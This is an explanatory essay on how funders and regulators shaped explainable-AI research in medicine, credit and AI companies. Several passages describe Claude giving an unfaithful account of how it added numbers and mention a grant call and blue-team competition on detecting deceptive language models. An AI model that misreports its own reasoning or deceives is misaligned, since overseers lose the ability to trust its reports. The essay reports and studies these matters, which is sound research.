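# How funders' needs have shaped what explainability research tries to explain

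## What it means to explain an AI system, and how a funder can shape the answer

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making an AI system's outputs understandable to people. An explanation might be a heat map that shows a doctor which part of a scan mattered to a diagnosis, a sentence that gives a loan applicant the bank's reason for refusing, or a diagram of the computations inside a chatbot. Many researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. They agree much less on what an explanation is, partly because the hospitals, lenders, armed forces and AI companies that support the research have wanted explanations for different purposes.

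### Why a neural network is hard to explain

A conventional program is a list of instructions that a person wrote. To add 36 and 59, for example, a programmer can write the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. If someone asks why the program returned 95, it can print those steps, and the printout is accurate because the program consists of those steps.

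Early AI worked in much this way. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US military's research agency, describes early systems that drew logical inferences over symbols a person could more or less read. These systems could produce a trace of their inferences, which served as the basis for an explanation. But they cost too much to build and broke down on the complexities of the real world, and machine learning overtook them.

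A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the network's outputs fit the training data. It contains no rules written by a person. Anthropic's language model Claude, for example, learned to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the strategies a model learns lie in the billions of computations it performs for every word it writes, and they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Anyone who has the weights can print them, but can't tell from the printout how the model works.

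Researchers call a system like this a black-box model because people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it turns one into the other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to understand, or because a company owns it and keeps it secret. Research can gradually make a complicated model easier to understand, but only the owner, a court or a regulator can end the secrecy. Claude is a black box to outsiders for both reasons, but to Anthropic's own staff only because of its complexity.

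### Local and global, post hoc and inherent, faithful and plausible

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as why a model answered 95 to a particular sum. A global explanation accounts for how the model behaves in general, such as how it adds. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that people want local explanations when they need a justification for a particular decision, such as a rejected loan, and global ones when they are doing science or looking for bias.

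The schoolbook program is an inherently interpretable model, meaning that a person can read how it gets from input to output. Claude is not, so any explanation of how it adds has to be post hoc, or produced after the fact for a model that wasn't built to be understood. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most techniques for explaining language models are post hoc. Rudin thinks such explanations are the wrong tool for high-stakes decisions. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the original model, so nobody would need the black box, and that any other explanation must be wrong somewhere.

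The two kinds are less distinct than their names suggest. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, say the field has no consistent test for inherent explainability. Under the test they propose, a large regression (a weighted sum of many variables) may fail while a sparse neural network could pass. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some words more weight than others. Several researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the model reaches its output.

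Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish two qualities that people often confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to its reader. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. When they traced the computation inside the model, they found two parallel paths, one roughly estimating the total and the other working out the last digit exactly, which then combined to give 95. Claude's explanation was plausible but unfaithful, because it described a method the model hadn't used. Anthropic's guess is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

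The traced account is closer to what happened, but even on short prompts the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation. Anthropic also warns that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that explanations lose information because they are approximations, so they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

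It is hard to measure whether an explanation describes how a system works, because the obvious checks test something else. One check compares the explanation's predictions with the system's outputs. The carrying method of addition would do very well on this test, since it predicts Claude's answer to every sum that Claude gets right, but it would still be the wrong account of how Claude adds. Rudin gives an example with higher stakes. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with. A simplified copy of such a model could reproduce its predictions using a rule about race that the original never applies.

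Another way to check an explanation is to test whether people make better decisions with it. Jacovi and Goldberg challenge this check by imagining a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would carry no information about how the model reached its output.

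Plausibility still has value. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that explanations may serve users better if they prioritize plausibility in context over algorithmic detail, though it still lists faithfulness and factual truth as separate requirements. For a ten-year-old who asks why 36 + 59 is 95, the carrying explanation is better because it is correct arithmetic and the child can use it on paper. An engineer who wants to know whether Claude will add unusual numbers correctly needs to know about the parallel paths, and the carrying explanation would mislead her.

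### Four things an explanation leaves open

"Explain the model" is therefore an incomplete request. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) fills in what is missing by drawing on means-end epistemology, a theory of knowledge that says a person ought to adopt certain means if and only if they further that person's ends. Buchholz treats an explanation method as a means, or "instrument", to an end that depends on the topic (what someone wants explained), the stakeholder (to whom) and the goal (why). If any of these changes, a different instrument may be the right one. On this view, much of the field's disagreement about methods comes from disagreement about ends.

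He sorts existing methods accordingly, and admits that the details of the sorting are debatable:

| Instrument | What it explains | To whom | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, which imitates a complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a prediction | predictions in one part of the data | people who operate the system or decide with its help | trust in the system |
| Counterfactual statement: "with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 you would have got the loan" | how input relates to output | the person whom the decision affects | to inform, to give grounds for a challenge, to show how to get a different result |
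| Captions that name the visible marks of a bird species in a photograph | how input relates to output | operators and decision-makers | trust in the system |
| Captions for a self-driving car, which come from the parts of the scene that its network weights most | the system's internal state | operators and decision-makers | predicting what the car will do |

The counterfactual statement shows why purpose needs its own column. Buchholz accepts it as a way to spot and contest an adverse decision. It may fail as advice, because it leaves out causes and effects in the world where the applicant has to act. She may raise her income by the stated amount and still not get the loan.

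Researchers have also studied whom explanations are for. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system: those who create it, those who operate it, those who make decisions with its help, those affected by the decisions, those whose data trained it, and those who examine it afterwards. Their interests can conflict. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a lower risk score, but the lender worries that applicants who know this will game the system. In a military scenario, a person whom the system is meant to recognise as a target would want to know how to avoid being recognised and shot.

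But a person's role does not determine what they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that role-based schemes confuse what people know with what they want from the system. Buchholz makes a similar point with the example of a loan applicant who is curious about machine learning. She may ask why the bank turned her down, and then how the system works inside. Her role stays the same, but the topic changes, and she needs a different instrument for each question.

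Buchholz's principle is that an instrument is suitable if it furthers the end, but someone still has to choose how to measure whether an explanation does that. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three ways. Researchers can test an explanation on the real task with real users, such as doctors making diagnoses. They can give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. Or they can leave people out and score a formal proxy for clarity, such as how few variables a model uses. The third way is the cheapest, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

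Most researchers seem to skip those experiments. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and could confirm a test on people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the search looked in titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not for the common phrase "user study". An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, is probably the better guide. It found that one in five evaluated with actual users.

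### Who counts as a funder, and what a funder controls

Here, a funder is anyone who pays for research or whose purchasing needs lead to its being funded. This includes government agencies such as DARPA, philanthropies, and companies that pay staff to study their own models, as Anthropic does.

A firm may also fund explainability work because a regulator demands explanations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law in force since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful" information about the logic behind certain automated decisions, as Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) recount in *Explainability in AI Policies*. A bank that has to answer requests for this information will buy or build a tool to do so. The regulator creates this demand, but Buchholz observes that neither the GDPR nor the draft of the EU's AI Act specifies the purpose of its transparency rules. Nannini and colleagues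 reviewed EU, US and UK documents and found that policies often rest on coarse notions of explanation. Where the law is unspecific, firms can choose explanations that suit them.

A funder can shape research by naming the problem. In 2026 the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences invited proposals, with budgets of $300,000 to $1 million, for methods that detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in language models. It defined deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. It also excluded some neighbouring topics, including AI for science and better collaboration between people and AI, unless the applicant tied them to deception.

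A funder can also shape the answer by specifying who the explanation is for. Applicants to DARPA's programme asked whether the user would be a novice or an expert. DARPA replied in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the user would be an expert in the subject at hand, with no expertise in AI. This left out both engineers debugging a network and members of the public affected by a decision.

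The funder can also set the measure of success. A presentation by Gunning, who managed the DARPA programme, lists measures of an explanation's effectiveness that include users' ratings of its clarity, their understanding of the system, their performance and their trust. Schmidt Sciences asked for tools that beat methods with no access to a model's weights. Its *AI Interpretability* announces a competition in which "blue teams" must uncover deceptive behaviours that they do not know about in advance. Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 might get a high rating for clarity, but it would not help a blue team.

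Finally, a funder can give or withhold access to models, data and computing power. Anthropic's researchers could trace the sum because their employer owns the model. Journalists at ProPublica had no such access when they investigated COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. They fitted their own model to its scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race, a conclusion that Rudin says their method could not support. Funders can pay for some kinds of access, as Schmidt Sciences did when it offered its grantees computing resources and credits for using the leading companies' models. Bau's *AI Action Plan RFI* urged the US government in 2025 to give sustained funding to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a research facility he directs, and to have federal agencies reserve computing power for interpretability.

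Funders can do these things, but that doesn't show that any funder changed what researchers did. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the paper by Tomsett and colleagues. One of its six scenarios is a military strike, but the other five include web advertising and route planning on a phone. A grant call may also attract people who were already working on its subject.

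The question matters most for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when no one is checking. Alignment researchers have their own views on what needs explaining, to whom, for what purpose and how to judge an explanation. Do the methods that hospitals, lenders, armed forces and AI companies paid for meet alignment researchers' needs, or did those funders steer the field away from them?

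## Medicine: explanations that let a doctor accept or reject advice

In the spring of 1972, doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University began discussing how to make programs that interpret medical data more intelligent. The result was MYCIN, which asked a doctor questions about a patient with a serious infection, worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended drugs.

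Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Preface* (1984) to their book on the MYCIN experiments acknowledges the funders of the program and of the projects that grew out of it over a decade. Several were health organizations: the Bureau of Health Services Research and Evaluation, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the National Library of Medicine and the Kaiser Family Foundation. The funders also included the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA provided most U.S. funding for AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s, while NIH funded AI research related to health care.

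None of these funders seems to have asked for explanations. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own history, traces the idea to a debugging aid. Shortliffe had added a command that displayed, in programming code, the rule behind each question MYCIN asked. The group realised that the same rule in English would tell a doctor why the question mattered. Then in 1973 Gorry, a researcher at MIT, argued in an essay that a medical program must explain its actions in terms a physician can understand, so that experts can correct its facts and deductions. The Stanford group thought it obvious that doctors, too, would accept advice more readily if it came with reasons. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for how they treat patients, so they need to understand a recommendation before acting on it, and sometimes they need persuading.

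### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Each of MYCIN's rules had conditions, a conclusion and a number for how strongly the conditions supported it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation that shows how the program explained itself. By question 15, MYCIN has established that the bacterium is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a category based on a laboratory stain) and able to grow with or without oxygen. Question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital.

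If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints Rule 37. Under this rule, given the three established facts, an infection caught outside hospital would be strong evidence (0.8) that the bacterium belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints Rule 3, one level up, which uses the family to identify the bacterium.

HOW goes in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its basis. When the doctor asks how MYCIN reached the conclusion that the bacterium can grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cites Rule 27, which gave 0.8 to that conclusion and 0.2 to the alternative that it grows only without oxygen. When the doctor asks where the stain result came from, MYCIN displays that the doctor supplied it in answer to question 11.

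The program could do this because it kept a record of the consultation as a tree of goals and the rules it had tried for each. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down it. These explanations were faithful, like the printout from the schoolbook addition program, and they were also useful for rejecting advice. A doctor who realised that the answer to question 11 was wrong could see which conclusions depended on it.

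### What doctors said they wanted

The Stanford group later tested its intuition about acceptance. For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians around the time of a Stanford course on medical computing in August 1980. Of these, 85 had registered for the course, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

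| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

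When physicians rated what they wanted from computer systems that give medical advice, explanation ranked first and perfect accuracy ranked near the bottom. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressive. They recommended explanations that were "understandable and persuasive".

The survey is weaker evidence than its place in the field's history suggests. One of its two authors had built MYCIN, over half the respondents had signed up for a course taught by people who built such systems, and only 41% of the other doctors approached returned the form. Teach and Shortliffe admit that they can't generalise with certainty to the whole country, but they see no reason why a national survey would come out very differently. The low rating for perfection means that doctors would tolerate a consulting program that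 is sometimes wrong, as human consultants are, not that they cared little about accuracy.

The survey covered what would make a system acceptable to doctors. It didn't test whether explanations would help them make better decisions, or whether a persuasive explanation might lead them to accept bad advice. Despite its explanations, MYCIN never entered routine clinical use.

### Why a rule can be readable and still unexplained

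The limits of MYCIN's explanations became obvious when Clancey, a member of the group, tried to teach medical students with them. His tutoring program, GUIDON, reused MYCIN's rules on the assumption that knowledge good enough to treat patients would be good enough to teach. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student.

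One of his examples is the rule that a doctor shouldn't prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could print the rule and show when it had used it, but the program didn't contain the reason for the rule, which is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the child's teeth. A paediatrician who already knew the reason would need only the printed rule as a reminder, but a student would have to take it on trust.

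Experienced doctors also need the missing reason, to judge when to break a rule. If a seven-year-old had a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline would treat, curing it would matter more than avoiding discoloured teeth, but nothing in MYCIN's trace would help a doctor see that.

The order of the questions was no easier to explain. Sometimes the order of the conditions inside a rule reflected an expert's strategy, which nobody had written down. But MYCIN tried the rules themselves simply in the order someone had typed them in. A student who asked why the program considered alcoholism before steroids might therefore be looking for a medical reason that didn't exist.

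Clancey's remedy was to add what he called support knowledge, the causal account that justifies a rule. He wrote a program that explained 40 of MYCIN's rules about bacterial meningitis by placing each in the usual course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. Its explanation for the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of meningitis was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and lowers the patient's resistance.

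But causal explanation has no natural stopping point. An account of tetracycline can continue down to the chemistry of the bond between drug and bone. Clancey thought an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, so whether it satisfies depends on the listener. An explanation can also satisfy people without being true. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has discredited that explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

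He also found that physicians often couldn't justify the rules they believed in and followed, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had consciously taken. This makes MYCIN's inability to justify its rules seem less peculiar to machines. Clancey returned to the subject four decades later, when he joined the group that supplied psychological models of explanation to DARPA's programme.

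### The pneumonia model that learned the wrong lesson about asthma

Clancey could go back to the experts who wrote the rules, but a machine learning model's patterns come from data, and there may be no expert who had a reason for them.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of what can go wrong. In the 1990s, a US project on cost-effective health care trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.77.

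Another model in the project learned readable rules from the same data, including one that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals considered these patients to be in such danger that they often sent them straight to intensive care, which brought their death rate below average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma that care.

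The researchers could have removed the asthma rule, but they worried that the neural network might have learned other similar patterns that nobody knew to look for. So they decided against using it on patients and chose logistic regression, despite its lower score.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues showed that they might not have had to give up so much accuracy. Their model adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables, so a doctor can inspect every part. On data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients, it did at least as well as a random forest, which is much harder to read. It also learned the asthma pattern and similar ones for heart disease and chest pain, which probably get patients seen quickly too. An expert could correct a misleading curve by editing it.

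Researchers found the problem by reading an interpretable model trained on the same data as the neural network, before any patient was at risk. Nobody explained the neural network itself, though people often cite this case as proof that doctors need explanations of black-box models. The case supports Rudin's preference for inherently interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, at least where the data are a table of named variables. This approach is harder to apply to X-rays, where the variables are pixels and a curve for each one would mean nothing to a doctor.

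The researchers also needed medical knowledge to see the problem. The explanation showed that the model linked asthma to survival, but they had to supply the fact about intensive care themselves, much as MYCIN's users had to supply the fact about teeth.

### What US law expects a doctor to be able to review

Since December 2016, US law has given software developers a commercial reason to explain their products to doctors. The 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information of the kind found in patient records and clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. And its purpose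 must be to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The last criterion resembles MYCIN's idea of explanation, but the FDA reads it differently. The agency issued draft interpretations in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in 2022 (Faruq and Deoras, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The 2022 version drew criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA published a revision on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January.

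The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers tell the doctor what the software is for, which patients it suits and what inputs it needs. Developers should also describe, in plain language, the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The output should give relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. These recommendations aren't binding, and developers may satisfy the criterion in other ways.

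Very little of this requires anyone to know what the model computed. A developer could describe a neural network's training data and trial results without being able to explain how it reached any single recommendation. The guidance says doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to their patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. But it treats this as one aid among several, and says developers should describe the basis of a recommendation however complex or secret the software is. A feature like MYCIN's WHY command would help a product qualify, but so might a good account of how the model was developed and how well it did in tests.

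The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. It therefore counts a program that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, whatever explanation comes with the alarm. Its reasoning is based on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, which gets worse under time pressure.

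The FDA is now more relaxed about single recommendations. It still holds that software which gives one answer, instead of a list of options, goes beyond supporting a doctor. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, which is close to what MYCIN did.

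The criterion depends on what the software is meant to do. A developer may sometimes have to test whether doctors can use the information, but the FDA doesn't ask for proof that doctors notice when the software is wrong.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch a wrong model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians decide when to accept or reject an AI's advice. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

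The clinicians then saw predictions from an AI model, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heat maps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For some cases, Jabbour and colleagues used deliberately biased models, including one that leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The heat maps for these models highlighted areas with little bearing on the disease, so an attentive clinician had a chance to spot that something was wrong.

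| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models hurt clinicians' performance far more than the normal ones helped it, and heat maps didn't prevent that harm. Adding heat maps to the biased models appeared to improve performance by about two points, but the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps may have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

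These were written cases, and most clinicians had no experience with the particular model. A heat map is also only one kind of explanation, and perhaps not a very good one. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds with 220 physicians reading chest X-rays. One marked the suspicious area on the patient's own image, and the other compared the image with typical examples of the diagnosis. When the AI's advice was right, physicians who saw the marked area were correct 93% of the time, against 85% for those who saw the examples. When the advice was wrong, both groups did very badly, at 24% and 26%, so marking the area did not protect physicians from incorrect advice.

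Researchers still often measure acceptance, as the MYCIN group did. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025), Hur and colleagues asked 63 surgeons and physicians how much blood to prepare for an operation, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They scored how far each doctor moved towards the recommendation, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.50 with the recommendation alone. It was 0.61 with a chart from SHAP, a feature attribution method that estimates how much each input contributed to the recommendation, and 0.73 with both the chart and a written clinical explanation.

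Explanations made doctors more willing to take the advice, and clinical language worked best, so this is a success by the standard of the 1980 survey. But the score rises whenever a doctor moves towards the AI's advice, even if the advice is wrong. A hospital that bought explanations because of these results would be buying something that persuades doctors, and would still need to find out whether it made them better at rejecting wrong advice.

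Fluent language models raise the same problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had access to recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, even though all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI and could consult their usual references. The trial didn't isolate the effect of explanations, but it suggests that giving doctors the means to check advice is far from enough to make them catch its mistakes. Newer, stronger models presumably make fewer errors, which may make the remaining ones harder to notice.

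### Explain the model, or test it?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) had already argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors shouldn't expect much help of this kind. They consider a heat map that highlights part of a lung on an X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia. The map shows which area was important to the model, but not what in that area mattered. The model might have responded to the cloudy patch that a radiologist would look for, or to an irrelevant texture in the same place. The doctor has to guess which, and will tend to assume it was the patch, so a map that highlights a plausible area is reassuring even when the model relied on something irrelevant.

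They add that doctors usually can't tell when a post hoc explanation is wrong. They would rather see thorough validation of the model, including on patients from other hospitals, than an explanation for each decision.

One reply is that this objection applies only to post hoc explanations. The pneumonia researchers could read their additive model directly, so a doctor would not have to guess what an explanation meant. Another reply is that explanations may be more useful to people looking for faults in a model than to a doctor with a patient waiting. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found, partly by using heat maps, that models which seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on features such as text markers at the edge of the image. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use but object to treating an explanation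 as a reason to trust a particular decision. The experiments with clinicians mostly support their objection.

London (2019) goes further and questions whether medicine needs such explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without being sure why it works. They do so because experience and trials show that the drugs help. Plausible medical theories, meanwhile, have often been wrong. London concludes that a hospital should care first about whether a system is accurate and reliable at a well-defined task, and that insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate system. Clancey's physicians, who followed good rules they couldn't justify, support his argument.

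The asthma case is the obvious problem for this view. The neural network was the most accurate model on the patients' records, and more records of the same kind would have confirmed that. The records showed only how patients fared under the care they had actually received, not how they would fare once the model started to change that care. But this is only an argument against testing models on past records. Regulators don't approve a drug because it correlates with recovery in old files, and a trial that compared patients triaged with and without the model could have revealed the danger. However, the trial might have revealed it through patients' deaths, whereas the readable rule revealed it without harming anyone. London's comparison with drugs works best for systems that have been through trials as demanding as those for drugs, and many clinical models haven't.

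The comparison is also weaker because a tablet of lithium is the same in every hospital, while a model may be used with different scanners, patients and record-keeping, and its accuracy can fall without anyone noticing. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) therefore argue that doctors need to know how developers trained and validated a system, as well as its accuracy figure, so that they can judge when it is likely to fail. They don't think doctors need an explanation of every decision. The FDA now recommends providing similar information about training and validation.

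Some public funding has moved in the same direction. In 2024 ARPA-H, a US health research agency modelled on DARPA, launched a programme called PRECISE-AI to develop tools that detect and correct declines in the performance of clinical models. Such a tool could warn a hospital that its pneumonia model had become less accurate. It would have been less useful in the 1990s, when the problem was a pattern the model had learned from accurate records.

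## Credit and data protection: explanations that give a lawful reason

Unlike a doctor who gets advice from a model, a loan applicant can't overrule a refusal. She can correct a mistake in her records, complain of discrimination or try to qualify next time, but to do any of these she needs to know why the lender turned her down. US and European law both entitle her to some kind of answer, so a lender needs explanations to use a model legally.

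### What a US lender has to tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age and several other characteristics. Since 1976 it has also required a lender that refuses an applicant credit to give her the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, and its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) describes this duty as a way to prevent and expose discrimination and to let applicants improve their credit or get a lender's mistakes corrected.

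The CFPB's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for denying her the loan, the notice has to include "age of automobile", even if that looks odd. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address long enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

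In effect, the law requires faithful explanations but very little detail. An applicant who is told that she was refused because of her length of residence can probably guess that it was too short, but if the reason given is the age of her car, she may find it harder to guess whether the car was too old or too new.

The CFPB used to explain what this meant for AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender can't escape the duty because its algorithm is too complex to understand. The 2023 circular dealt with lenders who tick the nearest item on the CFPB's sample form. The CFPB argued that if an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason probably isn't lawful, even if the lender treats profession as a clue to future income. If an algorithm cuts a customer's credit limit because of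 where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender may have to name the type of shop or goods.

Both circulars have been withdrawn. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the first to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025), an accounting firm's summary, lists the second among the documents withdrawn with it. The Act, the regulation and the official commentary remain in force, and the circulars had never imposed legal requirements of their own. A lender with a neural network must therefore still give applicants accurate and specific reasons, but it has less official guidance on how specific they must be and so more room to choose a vague one.

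### How a scorecard ranks its reasons

Lenders could meet this duty fairly easily while they used scorecards. A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant lost the most points.

But lost compared with whom? The commentary accepts two comparisons: the average points of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or the average points of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. Here is an invented applicant who scored 95 when the pass mark was 120:

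| Factor | Her points | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 5 | 65 | 25 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 12 | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| Age of automobile | 15 | 20 | 5 | 22 | 7 |
| Total | 95 | 122 | 27 | 152 | 57 |

Under the first method her main problem is debt, and under the second it is her payment history. Both answers are lawful and true. From the first, she learns what separates her from people who only just got a loan, which is probably more useful if she wants to apply again. So even for a model that anyone can read, the "main reason" depends on which baseline the lender chooses.

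The points on a scorecard are at least clear. A scorecard only adds, so the applicant gets 30 points for her debt whatever her payment history. A machine learning model can count debt heavily against one applicant and not at all against another, depending on the rest of the file. When it does, there is no column of points to read off, so someone has to construct one.

### Who pays to explain a credit model

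Lenders pay for this work, as do the companies that make credit scores and the vendors that sell software to both. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) describes poor explainability as an obstacle to banks and insurers that want to adopt AI. The paper, written for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors, cites an industry survey in which explainability was the top issue that firms raised with their supervisors.

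In response, Equifax, a credit bureau, developed a neural network constrained so that it could produce reasons for its scores, and FICO, which makes the best-known US credit score, ran a public competition. Vendors also sell tools that explain a lender's existing model. Seven companies took part in a 2022 evaluation of such tools by the research centre FinRegLab and Stanford researchers.

However, the explanation methods that the credit industry now relies on most came from university researchers. SHAP was among the methods that UK financial firms used most widely, according to a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP at the University of Washington with money from the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the American Cancer Society. LIME, the main alternative,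 was developed at the same university with support from US military research funders, and DARPA cited it in its 2016 call for proposals. Credit law created a large market for feature attribution, but other funders had paid for much of the early research.

### Sharing out the blame with Shapley values

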